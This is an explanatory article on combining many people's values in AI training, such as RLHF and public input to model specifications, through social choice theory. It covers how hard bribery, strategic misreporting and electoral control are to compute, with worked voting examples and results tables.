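# Resistance of AI value aggregation to bribery and control

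## How are many people's values combined in one AI system?

Value aggregation in artificial intelligence (AI) means combining many people's judgments into one standard for how an AI system should behave. People who use the same chatbot disagree about politics, risk, humour and what counts as a helpful answer, yet the chatbot needs some default behaviour. A developer who wants that default to reflect more than the developer's own views asks a group of participants to compare options, such as two answers to a question, two written principles or two policies, and report their judgments. Researchers call these participants voters, labelers, annotators or users, depending on the setting. An aggregation rule then combines their reports into a single result.

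People can gain by attacking such a procedure. Someone with money can pay participants to report views they do not hold, and someone with access can add or remove participants or change the options. Economists and political theorists have long compared the merits of voting rules in social choice theory, and since the late 1980s computer scientists have studied how hard it is to attack an election. Their questions now apply to AI because the usual way of training a chatbot includes a kind of election.

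### Training on comparisons

The usual way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described it as the main method OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make their language models more capable and easier to control. RLHF has four steps.

1. The developer has a language model write several answers to the same prompt.
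2. People see two of the answers and pick the better one by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Many of them are contractors from platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Upwork. Some versions of the method ask for a ranking or a score instead.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model is a function, usually a second neural network, that gives every answer a number.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that get high numbers.

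The third step needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b when the answers have scores u(a) and u(b):

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

The probability that one answer is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring answer is chosen about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points, about 95%. To fit the scores, the developer searches for the ones that make the choices in the dataset most probable, adding a small penalty on large scores so that there is exactly one solution.

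The formula is a reasonable description of one slightly inconsistent person, but RLHF datasets pool choices from many people. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the identity of the person who chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that influences a comparison but never reaches the reward model. Suppose 70% of participants firmly prefer *a* and 30% just as firmly prefer *b*. The pooled data is the same as if every participant mildly preferred *a* and chose it 70% of the time. The fit scores *a* about 0.85 points above *b* in both cases, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

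### A voting rule nobody chose

Comparing the fit with some ordinary voting rules makes it easier to see how it handles disagreement. In plurality voting, each participant names one favourite, and the option named most often wins. In approval voting, each participant marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each participant's ranking (with three options, two points for first place, one for second, none for last) and orders the options by total points. Copeland voting compares every pair of options by majority vote and orders the options by how many of these comparisons they win. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head, and sometimes there is none.

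The choice among these rules can decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 participants and three options.

| Participants | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Plurality elects B, with nine first places. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and recounts, elects A. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, so Copeland voting ends in a three-way tie and there is no Condorcet winner.

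A Borda total can also be read as a win rate. C's 25 points mean that participants ranked it above another option 25 times out of a possible 46 (23 participants, two rivals), a win rate of 54%. Pairwise comparisons provide the same kind of win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry-Luce model to pooled data ranks the options in exactly the order of their average win rates. RLHF is therefore in effect a Borda count, and the training in the fourth step pushes the language model towards the Borda winner.

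Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derived an equation that shows why. For every option x, the fitted scores r satisfy

$$\text{observed win rate}(x) = \lambda\, r(x) + \text{predicted win rate}(x)$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large scores, and the predicted win rate is the one that follows from putting the fitted scores into the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. Take two options, one with a higher fitted score than the other. Both terms on the right are larger for the option with the higher score, so its observed win rate must be higher too.

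Developers ended up with this rule because they picked a convenient statistical model, not because they judged the rule on its merits. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that the model brought a Borda count with it even where developers meant to stay neutral about how to weigh people against each other. To show how this can matter, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If, for example, 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from a mention of the grant and 20% gain twenty units, mentioning it yields an average gain of 3.2 units per user. But it loses four comparisons out of five, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Better fitting cannot fully fix this. Procaccia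 and colleagues proved that no method recovers the average reward from comparisons for every possible population, even with two participants, two options and unlimited data.

The effect also appears in real training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half of the comparisons followed an instruction to prefer helpful answers and the other half an instruction to prefer harmless ones. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model fitted to the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one fitted to both. The two halves acted like two blocs of voters, and the compromise between them was a by-product of fitting one model to both.

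The proof that RLHF matches a Borda count assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any shape. According to *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, labeling operations often oversample some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, and different groups of participants label different pairs. Either practice changes the rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) shows that when the reward function has to be linear, the fit can fail to rank a above b even though every participant does, which a true Borda count never does. A Borda count is therefore a good first approximation of RLHF, but real pipelines depart from it in ways that their operators may not have measured.

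### Six designs

Pooling is one way to combine judgments among several. Researchers and developers have used or proposed at least six designs.

- Pooled reward learning is the RLHF procedure above. The developer puts all comparisons into one dataset and fits one reward model to it.
- Pairwise-majority rules start from a record of which option the majority prefers in each pair. The designer then builds a ranking from these majorities, as Micha does with a variant of Copeland voting under the name leximax Copeland.
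- For medians of individual reward models, the developer fits a separate reward model to each participant's comparisons. The final score of an answer is the median, the middle value, of the individual scores.
- Rules based on average or worst-off welfare need an estimate of how much each participant gains from each option, on a scale common to all. The winner is the option with the highest average gain or, in the worst-off version, the option whose least fortunate participant gains most.
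- Random choice of one participant is a lottery: the draw picks a participant, and that participant's favourite option wins. Over many draws each option wins about as often as its share of supporters.
- Under rules that demand supermajority or cross-group agreement, an option passes only if a large share of participants accept it, say two thirds, or if groups that usually disagree both accept it. Community Notes, the system on the platform X that attaches user-written notes to posts, works in the second way, with a statistical model that discounts the approval a note gets from ideological allies.

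### What an aggregation takes as given

In any design, someone must decide five things before counting starts: who takes part, what they report, which options they see, how much weight each report gets, and which rule produces the result. Someone can interfere with any of these decisions.

In RLHF, the participants are mostly people hired by a company, and they may not resemble the people who will live with the system. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on work on citizens' assemblies, where organisers select a small group to represent a whole population, or letting people elect representatives. Whoever controls recruitment has a lot of influence over the outcome.

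Participants usually report their preferences by choosing one of two answers, though they could also give a rating, a ranking or a written comment. Conitzer and colleagues want a format that is natural to give, informative about values and usable in training. An outsider can bribe participants to choose a different answer. Participants may also distort their reports without a bribe, since theorems from the 1970s rule out a general guarantee that honesty is in their interest.

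The options are a few of an immense number of possible answers, and the choice of which to include can change how the included options rank against each other. In the table above, the Borda count places C ahead of B, but if A, which finished last, is removed, B beats C by 13 to 10.

A pooled dataset gives every comparison equal weight, so a labeler who completes a thousand comparisons has ten times the weight of one who completes a hundred, unless the developer corrects for it. This is easy to overlook because pooling seems to treat all labelers equally. The choice of rule also affects the result. In the earlier example with 23 participants, changing the rule can make any of the three options win, even if no participant changes their mind.

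### Where collective input can enter

Comparing answers is a late step in building an AI system, and people could have a say much earlier. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) examine what the public might decide at each stage of development. They call this public influence "collective control" of AI. It differs from electoral control in voting theory, which means changing the structure of a vote by adding, deleting or splitting up participants or options.

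Their first stage is deciding whether to build the system at all. For software that filters job applications, the public could set a maximum level of bias for the finished product by taking the median of the thresholds people propose. Next, people could vote on the shares of different types of material in the training data and on what to exclude. Labeling follows, and then the choice of the model's architecture and training objectives, where Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily cite technical necessity and disregard public opinion. During fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, people could choose a set of written principles, much as voters fill several seats on a council. Another decision is whether the tested system is good enough to release. Once the system is running, there is no time to vote on each answer, so public input has to take the form of principles that people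 agreed on beforehand.

Each of these votes would have its own participants, reports, options, weights and rule, and need its own protection. The stages also depend on each other, because choices about data limit what a model can later produce. An attacker who expects to lose a vote on principles might therefore do better to try to influence the vote about data.

### What deployed systems do today

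Most of this remains a proposal. Bachmann and colleagues write that a few decision-makers still make the consequential choices centrally, and they point out that a system that ignores every participant still meets the formal requirement to treat them all equally. The laboratories' own documents broadly support the first point.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries each ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, and it acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. It then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content,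 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated procedure used these disagreements to draft changes to the document. An internal review adopted some changes, postponed others and set the rest aside, so even bribing every participant could not have changed the document without the reviewers' agreement.

That arrangement was still in place in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several things that prompt updates.

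Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), has named authors. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values that the company wants its Claude models to have, and they thank colleagues and outside reviewers for contributions and feedback. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports dialogues with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution. Anthropic consulted these groups but describes no rule for converting their views into text. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment that went further, in which researchers trained a model on principles gathered from a representative sample of US adults. In RLHF, by contrast, participants' reports enter the reward model directly, through a voting rule that few of them would know about.

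## In what ways can someone distort the result?

An attacker can distort the result of a vote by changing the reports or the set-up. Computational social choice, which studies voting with the tools of computer science, divides such attacks into strategic misreporting, bribery and electoral control. These categories were made for elections, but they also apply to AI training if we treat participants as voters and options as candidates.

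### Who acts and what changes

| Attack | Who acts | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misreporting | A participant | That participant's own report | Everyone else's reports, the participants, the options |
| Bribery | An outsider | The reports of participants the outsider picks | The participants and the options |
| Electoral control | Whoever runs the vote, or can influence how it is run | Who takes part, which options they compare, or how these are grouped | Each participant's preferences |

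Strategic misreporting, which voting theorists call manipulation, is submitting a false report to get a result one prefers. In the earlier example with 23 participants, the Borda count elected C with 25 points to B's 24. Nine participants ranked the options B, C, A. If two of them falsely report B, A, C, then C drops to 23 points and B, their first choice, wins.

Bribery entered the field with Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*. In their basic version, the briber knows every participant's ranking, has a favourite option *p* and may replace at most *k* rankings with anything at all. The question is whether *p* can be made to win. In a second version each participant *i* has a price π<sub>i</sub>, and the briber needs a set S of participants that is enough to elect *p* and fits a budget K:

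$$\sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \le K$$

A briber changes reports, as a misreporting participant does, and chooses whom to influence, as someone exercising control does.

The definition of bribery does not require a person who takes money. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats the datasets in an AI benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. A developer who trains a model on one of the test datasets raises that model in the dataset's ranking without changing the order of its rivals. Mathematically, this is shift bribery, in which the briber may only move a favoured candidate up a voter's ranking.

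Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced electoral control in a 1992 paper. *Control and Bribery in Voting* (Faliszewski and Rothe, 2016) contrasts it with bribery, which does not change who the candidates and voters are.

A voting rule is "resistant to control" if finding a successful attack of this kind is computationally hard. The phrase does not refer to AI systems that evade their operators, although "control" in AI safety usually means that people can oversee, correct or stop an AI system.

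### Twenty participants and three answers

A small example shows how far apart these attacks can be. Twenty participants rank three answers to the same prompt.

| Participants | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, C, B |
| 8 | B, C, A |

The Borda count gives A 24 points, B 23 and C 13. A reward model fitted to all sixty pairwise comparisons (three per participant) would therefore score A highest.

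No participant can gain by lying. Twelve already have their favourite, A, as the winner. The other eight want A to lose, but they have already put B first and A last, so no false report could give B more points or A fewer. They also couldn't make C, their second choice, win, because it would reach only 21 points even if all eight moved it to the top.

An outsider can change the result much more easily. Bribing one participant from the A, B, C group to report B, C, A takes two points from A and gives one to B, so B wins by 24 to 22. If the organiser instead adds one participant with the ranking B, C, A, B wins by 25 to 24. Removing one participant from the A, C, B group takes two points from A and none from B, so B wins by 23 to 22. The organiser has to choose carefully whom to remove, because removing someone from the A, B, C group also takes a point from B and leaves the two tied at 22.

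Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) also study microbribery in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*. The briber pays separately for each pairwise comparison that a participant changes, rather than for a whole ranking. This is closer to RLHF, where participants mostly compare pairs. In the example, A wins 24 of the 60 comparisons and B wins 23. If one A-supporter switches one comparison from A to B, the order reverses.

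Making B beat A head to head is harder, because twelve participants prefer A and eight prefer B. It takes three bribes (B wins 11 to 9), five added B-supporters (13 to 12) or five removed A-supporters (8 to 7). A bribe shifts the margin by as much as two additions because it takes a vote from A and gives it to B.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent alignment projects keep only the majority's choice on each pair before they fit the reward model, which turns the Borda count into Copeland voting. If a tie earns half a point, electing B under Copeland voting takes slightly less manipulation than making B beat A outright. After two bribes, or four additions or removals, A ties with both rivals while B still beats C, so B wins by 1.5 points to 1.

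Pairwise majorities can be easier to manipulate than a Borda count. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of the 24 datasets in one benchmark a developer would have to train on to rank a given model first. The median over 4,507 models was 12 when pairwise majorities decided the ranking and 22 when average win rate did, which orders models as a Borda count does. Most of those models start far behind the leader, whereas B starts one point behind.

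### Adding, deleting and partitioning

The six standard kinds of control apply one of three operations to either participants or options. Each kind can be constructive, aiming to make a given option win, or destructive, aiming to stop a given option from winning. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) introduced destructive control. A destructive attacker may delete other options but not the targeted one, because deleting it would make the task trivial.

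| Control by | In an election | In an alignment pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Adding participants | Getting one side's supporters to the polls | Recruiting extra labelers from a group whose views the recruiter knows |
| Deleting participants | Voting on a day or at a place that shuts some people out | Discarding labelers through a quality check that catches one side more often |
| Partitioning participants | Gerrymandering | Counting the winners of separate regional panels instead of pooling everyone |
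| Adding options | Entering a spoiler candidate | Entering many variants of one answer |
| Deleting options | Disqualifying a rival | Filtering out an answer before anyone compares it |
| Partitioning options | Making only some candidates go through a preliminary round | Letting an automated judge thin out some answers while others go straight to participants |

The formal problem usually lets the attacker add or delete at most *k* participants or options. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the smallest number that achieves the attacker's goal, which is closer to what a real attacker would want to know.

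Definitions of success also differ in whether the favoured option must win alone or may tie for first place. *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) illustrates this with an invented election in which four candidates tie. The organiser adds six voters so that her favourite wins alone. Her successor, who only wants to end that sole victory, deletes one of the other candidates, and the remaining three tie.

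Partitioning is the least intuitive operation. In the textbook version for participants, two groups each choose a winner, and then everyone chooses between the two winners. Political districts work a little differently, because the option that wins the most districts wins overall. Suppose the organiser applies this rule to the twenty participants by dividing them into five panels of four. The organiser fills each of three panels with two participants who rank the options A, B, C and two who rank them B, C, A. B beats A by 6 points to 4 in each of these panels, so B wins overall, although the pooled count favours A.

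Partitioning options means some must survive a first round before they meet the rest. In the example with 23 participants, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If two of them meet first and the winner faces the third, the third always wins, so whoever draws up the rounds chooses the result.

Real AI projects carry out several of these operations for ordinary reasons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information properly, reviews annotators whose work raises many flags. If the review confirms low quality, the project removes them and all their annotations, which is formally a deletion of participants. This protects the data as long as the flags identify careless annotators, but it would skew the data if they identified annotators with unpopular opinions.

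Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, shows how the choice of options can affect a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. The paper also found that the organisers had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, although their official list of retired models had 47 entries. The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others', which is a kind of influence not covered by adding, deleting or partitioning options. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They did not accuse the organisers of rigging it, and thought some of the problems might have built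 up gradually through successive design choices. Voting theory defines control by the attacker's aim, but unintended influences can shift a ranking just as far.

Adding options is also unusually easy in AI. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that anyone can copy a model's answer, or a whole model, and change it slightly. In the twenty-participant example, adding a near copy of B that everyone ranks just below B would make B win.

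### Baum's wider taxonomy

All these attacks take people's actual values as given. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, also counts as manipulation any action that alters society's combined values so that the outcome suits the actor better. This includes changing what people believe and changing who is alive to be asked.

Baum sorts manipulations by which of three decisions they affect: standing (who counts), measurement (how the system learns each individual's values), and aggregation (how it combines those values). Someone can attack each decision in the system's design or in its use. The examples in the table are Baum's.

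| | In design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats every change to the counting, even a hacker's, as a change of design. The voting-theory attacks fit fairly easily into the other cells. Adding or deleting participants affects standing. Misreporting and bribery affect measurement. Restricting the options does too, since Baum lists it among the ways a designer can steer what people report. His design column also covers authorised designers who choose whichever of several defensible rules favours them.

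The table includes killing rivals because a common proposal is to combine the values of all living people, which leaves out anyone who has been killed. Suppose one country builds a very powerful AI system that follows these combined values, while a second country spends its money on weapons instead. The second country could kill everyone in the first, and the system would then follow the values of the survivors. Past violence has a similar effect. Indigenous peoples are a small minority in the Americas partly because of genocide, so a system that counts today's population gives their values less weight than they would otherwise have had.

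Baum also mentions milder attacks on standing, such as telling opponents the wrong day to vote. If AI systems had standing, someone could copy the software many times and outvote everyone else.

The taxonomy is a useful checklist of places to look, but it doesn't indicate how likely each attack is. The war scenario requires an AI system so powerful that a state would kill for influence over it. When Baum wrote, the few AI systems that combined the values of many people were used mainly for research.

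### When is influence a distortion?

Baum's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include teaching ethics, which he considers good, so some further standard has to separate acceptable influence from the rest. He offers three tests. The first is whether an existing collective decision, such as a democratic law, supports or forbids the manipulation. The second is whether the manipulation improves or worsens the choice of who counts, or the way their values are measured and combined. The third is whether it is good or bad according to an ethical theory that does not depend on collective choice.

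The tests can give different results. The campaign for women's suffrage passes the second test because it corrected who counted. If only living people have standing, killing opponents doesn't fail that test either, because the dead no longer count. In that case, the killing is wrong only by the standards of the law or an independent ethical theory, so an AI system whose sole standard is the combined values of living people would have no grounds of its own to object.

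Persuasion changes what people think, even if they still report their views honestly. Baum considers open argument essential to a healthy democracy, but objects to disinformation and forced "re-education", which reward money and power over good reasons. Acceptable influence is easier to distinguish from unacceptable influence in a labeling task. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators commit to a judgment before seeing an AI-generated summary of the information each answer contains, and may then revise their judgment. The summary doesn't classify information as private or relevant, so it can help annotators notice details they missed without recommending an answer. A summary that appeared before the first judgment, or recommended an answer, would be harder to defend.

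Turnout drives change who takes part without making any report dishonest. Hemaspaandra and colleagues mention targeted get-out-the-vote advertising, alleged voter suppression, and a teacher who hands out course evaluations on a day when some unhappy students are absent. All of these are forms of control. In the twenty-participant example, one more B, C, A participant changes the result whether the organiser reminded an eligible person to take part or hired someone for their known opinion. The two cases differ under Baum's second test, since the reminder brings in a person who should have counted anyway. A drive that reminds only B's supporters is harder to judge, because each added participant has every right to take part but the organiser chose them for their answer.

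Researchers who study bribery attach no moral judgment to the word, even though payment looks like the clearest case of distortion. Faliszewski and colleagues wrote in 2006 that "bribes are simply payments". In 2008, Faliszewski and colleagues added that the same mathematics describes someone building a coalition, where the price represents how hard each person is to convince. That neutrality suits theorems about what a given budget can achieve, but it leaves open which payments are wrong.

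Developers pay most labelers for their time, so payment alone doesn't show bribery in AI training. A more plausible test is whether the pay depends on which answer the labeler picks, but this also catches some ordinary practice. Developers often give labelers written instructions about what to prefer, as in the helpful-and-harmless dataset described earlier. A labeler who ignores such instructions may lose the work. There is nothing wrong with this if the dataset is supposed to record how well answers meet a written standard, but if the developer presents the data as a record of what the labelers value, the instructions have replaced the labelers' values with the developer's.

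## Does the difficulty of computing an attack protect the result?

If the result of a vote depends on what participants report, anyone who can change enough reports can change the result. No usable rule is safe from every attack, so in the late 1980s Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested choosing a rule under which a successful attack may exist but takes far too long to find. They first applied the idea to strategic misreporting and extended it to electoral control in a 1992 paper. Faliszewski and colleagues' 2008 paper on Copeland voting describes a committee chair who could rig a vote but would need a million years of computing to work out how. *A Computational Complexity Study of Various Types of Electoral Control* (Neveling, 2021) compares the idea to cryptography, where a code is good enough if breaking it takes too long.

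### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² for an input of size n. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. Bribery is in NP under all the rules in this section, because a computer can check a proposed set of bribes by recounting the votes with the bribed participants' new reports.

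A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, a quick procedure that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same yes-or-no answer. NP-complete problems are NP-hard and in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. A briber facing 60 participants has about 10<sup>18</sup> groups to choose from, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 36 years, or 37,000 years with 70 participants.

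A rule is *immune* to an attack if the attack can never succeed. It is *vulnerable* if the attack sometimes succeeds and a fast algorithm can tell when. It is *resistant* if the attack sometimes succeeds but deciding whether it can succeed in a given vote is NP-hard. An attacker can therefore still beat a resistant rule, but finding out whether an attack can work may take a lot of computing.

### Four rules compared

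Each table cell gives the label for constructive attacks first, then the label for destructive attacks. "Condorcet" is the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and nobody otherwise. Copeland voting here gives half a point for a tie. In the bribery row, every participant has one vote and costs the same to bribe.

| Attack | Plurality | Approval | Condorcet | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
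| Adding participants | vulnerable / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / resistant |
| Deleting participants | vulnerable / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / resistant |
| Adding options | resistant / resistant | immune / vulnerable | immune / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable |
| Deleting options | resistant / resistant | vulnerable / immune | vulnerable / immune | resistant / vulnerable |
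| Bribery | vulnerable / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / resistant |

Hemaspaandra and colleagues compiled the control results for the first three rules, partly from the 1992 paper, and Faliszewski and colleagues proved the control results for Copeland voting. The bribery row draws on the 2006 paper that introduced the bribery problem, the Copeland paper, and *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010). A few of the original proofs contained mistakes, but all the results still hold. The 1992 argument that Condorcet voting resists deleting participants relied on participants with tied preferences, which the paper's model excludes, and Faliszewski and colleagues replaced it in 2008. Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected part of one of their own proofs in March 2026.

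Destructive attacks, which stop an option from winning, are often easier to compute than constructive ones, which make an option win. A destructive attacker needs only one successful challenger and can check the possible challengers one at a time. A constructive attacker has to get the option past every rival at once, and a change that helps against one rival may do nothing against another. This difficulty doesn't arise under plurality when the attack is on participants, because each ballot supports only one option. The briber can keep taking a vote from whichever option leads and giving it to their preferred option.

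Adding options can't turn an existing option into a Condorcet winner, because any rival that beat it head to head still does. Deleting other options can't make an existing Condorcet winner lose. Approval voting is immune to both attacks too, provided that participants judge each option separately. It loses that immunity if a new option makes an older one look worse and people withdraw their approval.

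The table does not include the Borda count, which RLHF approximates. Neveling describes Borda as rather resistant to control because several kinds of control have been proved NP-hard for it.

### Small changes, different answers

Details that look minor can change how hard an attack is to compute. Under plurality, bribery remains easy to compute if participants have different weights or different prices, but it is NP-complete if they have both, even with only two options.

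Weights alone are enough to make the obvious method, bribing the heaviest participant, fail. In an example by Faliszewski and colleagues, option *a* has two supporters of weight 4, *b* has one of weight 5, and the briber's favourite *p* has one of weight 2. The briber can bribe one supporter. Bribing the supporter of weight 5 gives *p* 7 votes, but *a* still wins with 8. Bribing a supporter of weight 4 gives *p* 6 votes, against 5 for *b* and 4 for *a*. A better method is to try every possible final vote total for the strongest rival. For each total, the briber bribes the heaviest supporters of every rival above it until all are at or below it, then uses any remaining bribes on the heaviest supporters left. There are few enough possible totals to try them all.

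A cautious briber may pay people to switch to weaker rivals rather than to *p*, since a sudden surge of support for *p* could attract attention. This is also easy to compute when voters differ only in price, but it is NP-complete when they differ only in weight, because the briber must then distribute heavy votes among the weaker rivals without letting any of them overtake *p*.

In approval voting, the difficulty of bribery depends on what each payment buys. In the standard problem, one bribe buys a participant's whole ballot. For example, six rivals might each have one approval too many for *p* to win, even after two bribes have given *p* two more approvals. Each participant worth bribing approves of three rivals. Two bribes can remove at most six approvals, so the briber has to find two participants whose approvals cover all six rivals without overlap. With more rivals and more bribes,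 this becomes exact cover by 3-sets, which is NP-complete. The problem is easy if the briber can instead pay for each change of a single approval. For every number of approvals *p* might end up with, the briber buys *p* the cheapest approvals needed to reach it, then deals separately with each rival who still has too many.

*Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar jump in difficulty for parliaments that give parties seats in proportion to their votes. The briber wants a coalition of parties to reach a certain share of seats, and pays each voter according to how far the bribe rearranges that voter's ranking. Planning the bribes is computationally easy if every party gets its proportional share, but NP-hard if parties need a minimum percentage of the vote to get any seats.

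Combining attacks can also change the answer. Faliszewski and colleagues showed in 2010 that an attacker on a plurality vote can combine adding, deleting and bribing participants and still compute the best plan quickly. They also showed that adding options, which can't help an attacker's preferred option win under approval voting by itself, can do so when combined with another attack. Suppose *p* has 50 approvals and *c* has 100. If the organiser adds another option with 100 approvals and pairs it with *c* in a preliminary round that eliminates tied options, both are eliminated and *p* wins.

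### The Partition example

Plurality bribery is NP-complete when voters have both weights and prices. The proof starts from Partition, the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with an even total can be split into two groups with equal sums.

A list of numbers can be turned into a bribery problem by creating one participant for each number and using that number as both the participant's weight and their price. There are two options, *p* and *c*, and every participant prefers *c*. The budget is half the total. Because weight equals price, the briber can buy at most half the total weight, but needs at least half for *p* to tie with *c*, which counts as winning here. The briber therefore succeeds only by buying participants whose weights add up to exactly half the total, which is possible if and only if the list can be split into two groups with equal sums.

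If five participants have weights 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, the total is 32 and the budget is 16. Bribing the participants with weights 6 and 10 costs exactly 16 and produces a tie, so the attack works. If the weights are instead 4, 6, 8, 10 and 14, the total is 42 and the budget is 21. All the weights are even, so no group of them adds up to 21. The briber can buy at most 20, for example with 6 and 14, and *p* loses by 20 to 22.

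A fast way of planning such bribes would therefore solve Partition, and with it every other problem in NP. (To require an outright win, add one participant of weight 1 and price 0 who already supports *p*.)

A standard technique called dynamic programming nevertheless solves realistic cases easily. It keeps a list of the totals that groups of participants can reach, rather than a list of the groups themselves. In the first example the list starts at 0. Adding the participant of weight 3 makes it 0 and 3, and adding the participant of weight 5 makes it 0, 3, 5 and 8. After the participant of weight 6, the list is 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. Adding the participant of weight 8 to the group that totals 8 gives 16, so the briber has a solution with weights 3, 5 and 8. Groups with the same total share one entry, so the list never has more entries than the budget has units, plus one for zero.

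If prices and weights differ, the briber records the greatest weight that each sum of money can buy. Let W(b) be the greatest weight obtainable for b. On reaching participant *i*, with weight w<sub>i</sub> and price π<sub>i</sub>, the briber updates every entry, from the largest b down:

$$W(b) \leftarrow \max\{\,W(b),\; W(b-\pi_i) + w_i\,\}$$

With 1,000 participants and a budget of $10,000 counted in cents, this computation takes about a billion simple updates, which a laptop can do in seconds, even though the number of possible groups has 302 digits. If there are more than two options, the briber also has to try each rival as the strongest survivor, along with each way of dividing the budget, but the running time is still polynomial in the number of participants and the budget.

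This doesn't contradict NP-completeness, because input size in the theorem is the number of digits needed to write the input down. A 60-digit price fits on one line, but a list with an entry for every smaller amount would be too long to store anywhere. Faliszewski and colleagues proved in 2006 that the problem becomes easy as soon as either the prices or the weights are small, and they pointed out that participants, who set the prices, may well keep them low. A labeler's weight in a pooled dataset is the number of comparisons they complete, which is at most in the thousands or so, and no labeling operation would produce the large numbers that the hard cases need.

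### Copeland voting

Copeland voting has the best record in the table against constructive attacks. Faliszewski and colleagues proved in 2008 that it resists every standard type of constructive control. They described this as the end of a 15-year search for a natural rule that has this resistance and whose winner is easy to compute. Copeland voting also resists both kinds of bribery. Its resistance to control also depends on how ties are scored. If tied options each get a full point, or no points, an attacker who can add unlimited options can quickly compute how to make a favourite win.

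Destructive control by adding or deleting options, by contrast, is easy to compute under Copeland. A Copeland score is a sum of separate head-to-head results, so each new option changes the gap between the target and a challenger by a fixed amount. If the challenger beats the new option and the target loses to it, the challenger gains a full point on the target. For each possible challenger, the attacker adds the options that help it gain most on the target. Deleting options works similarly.

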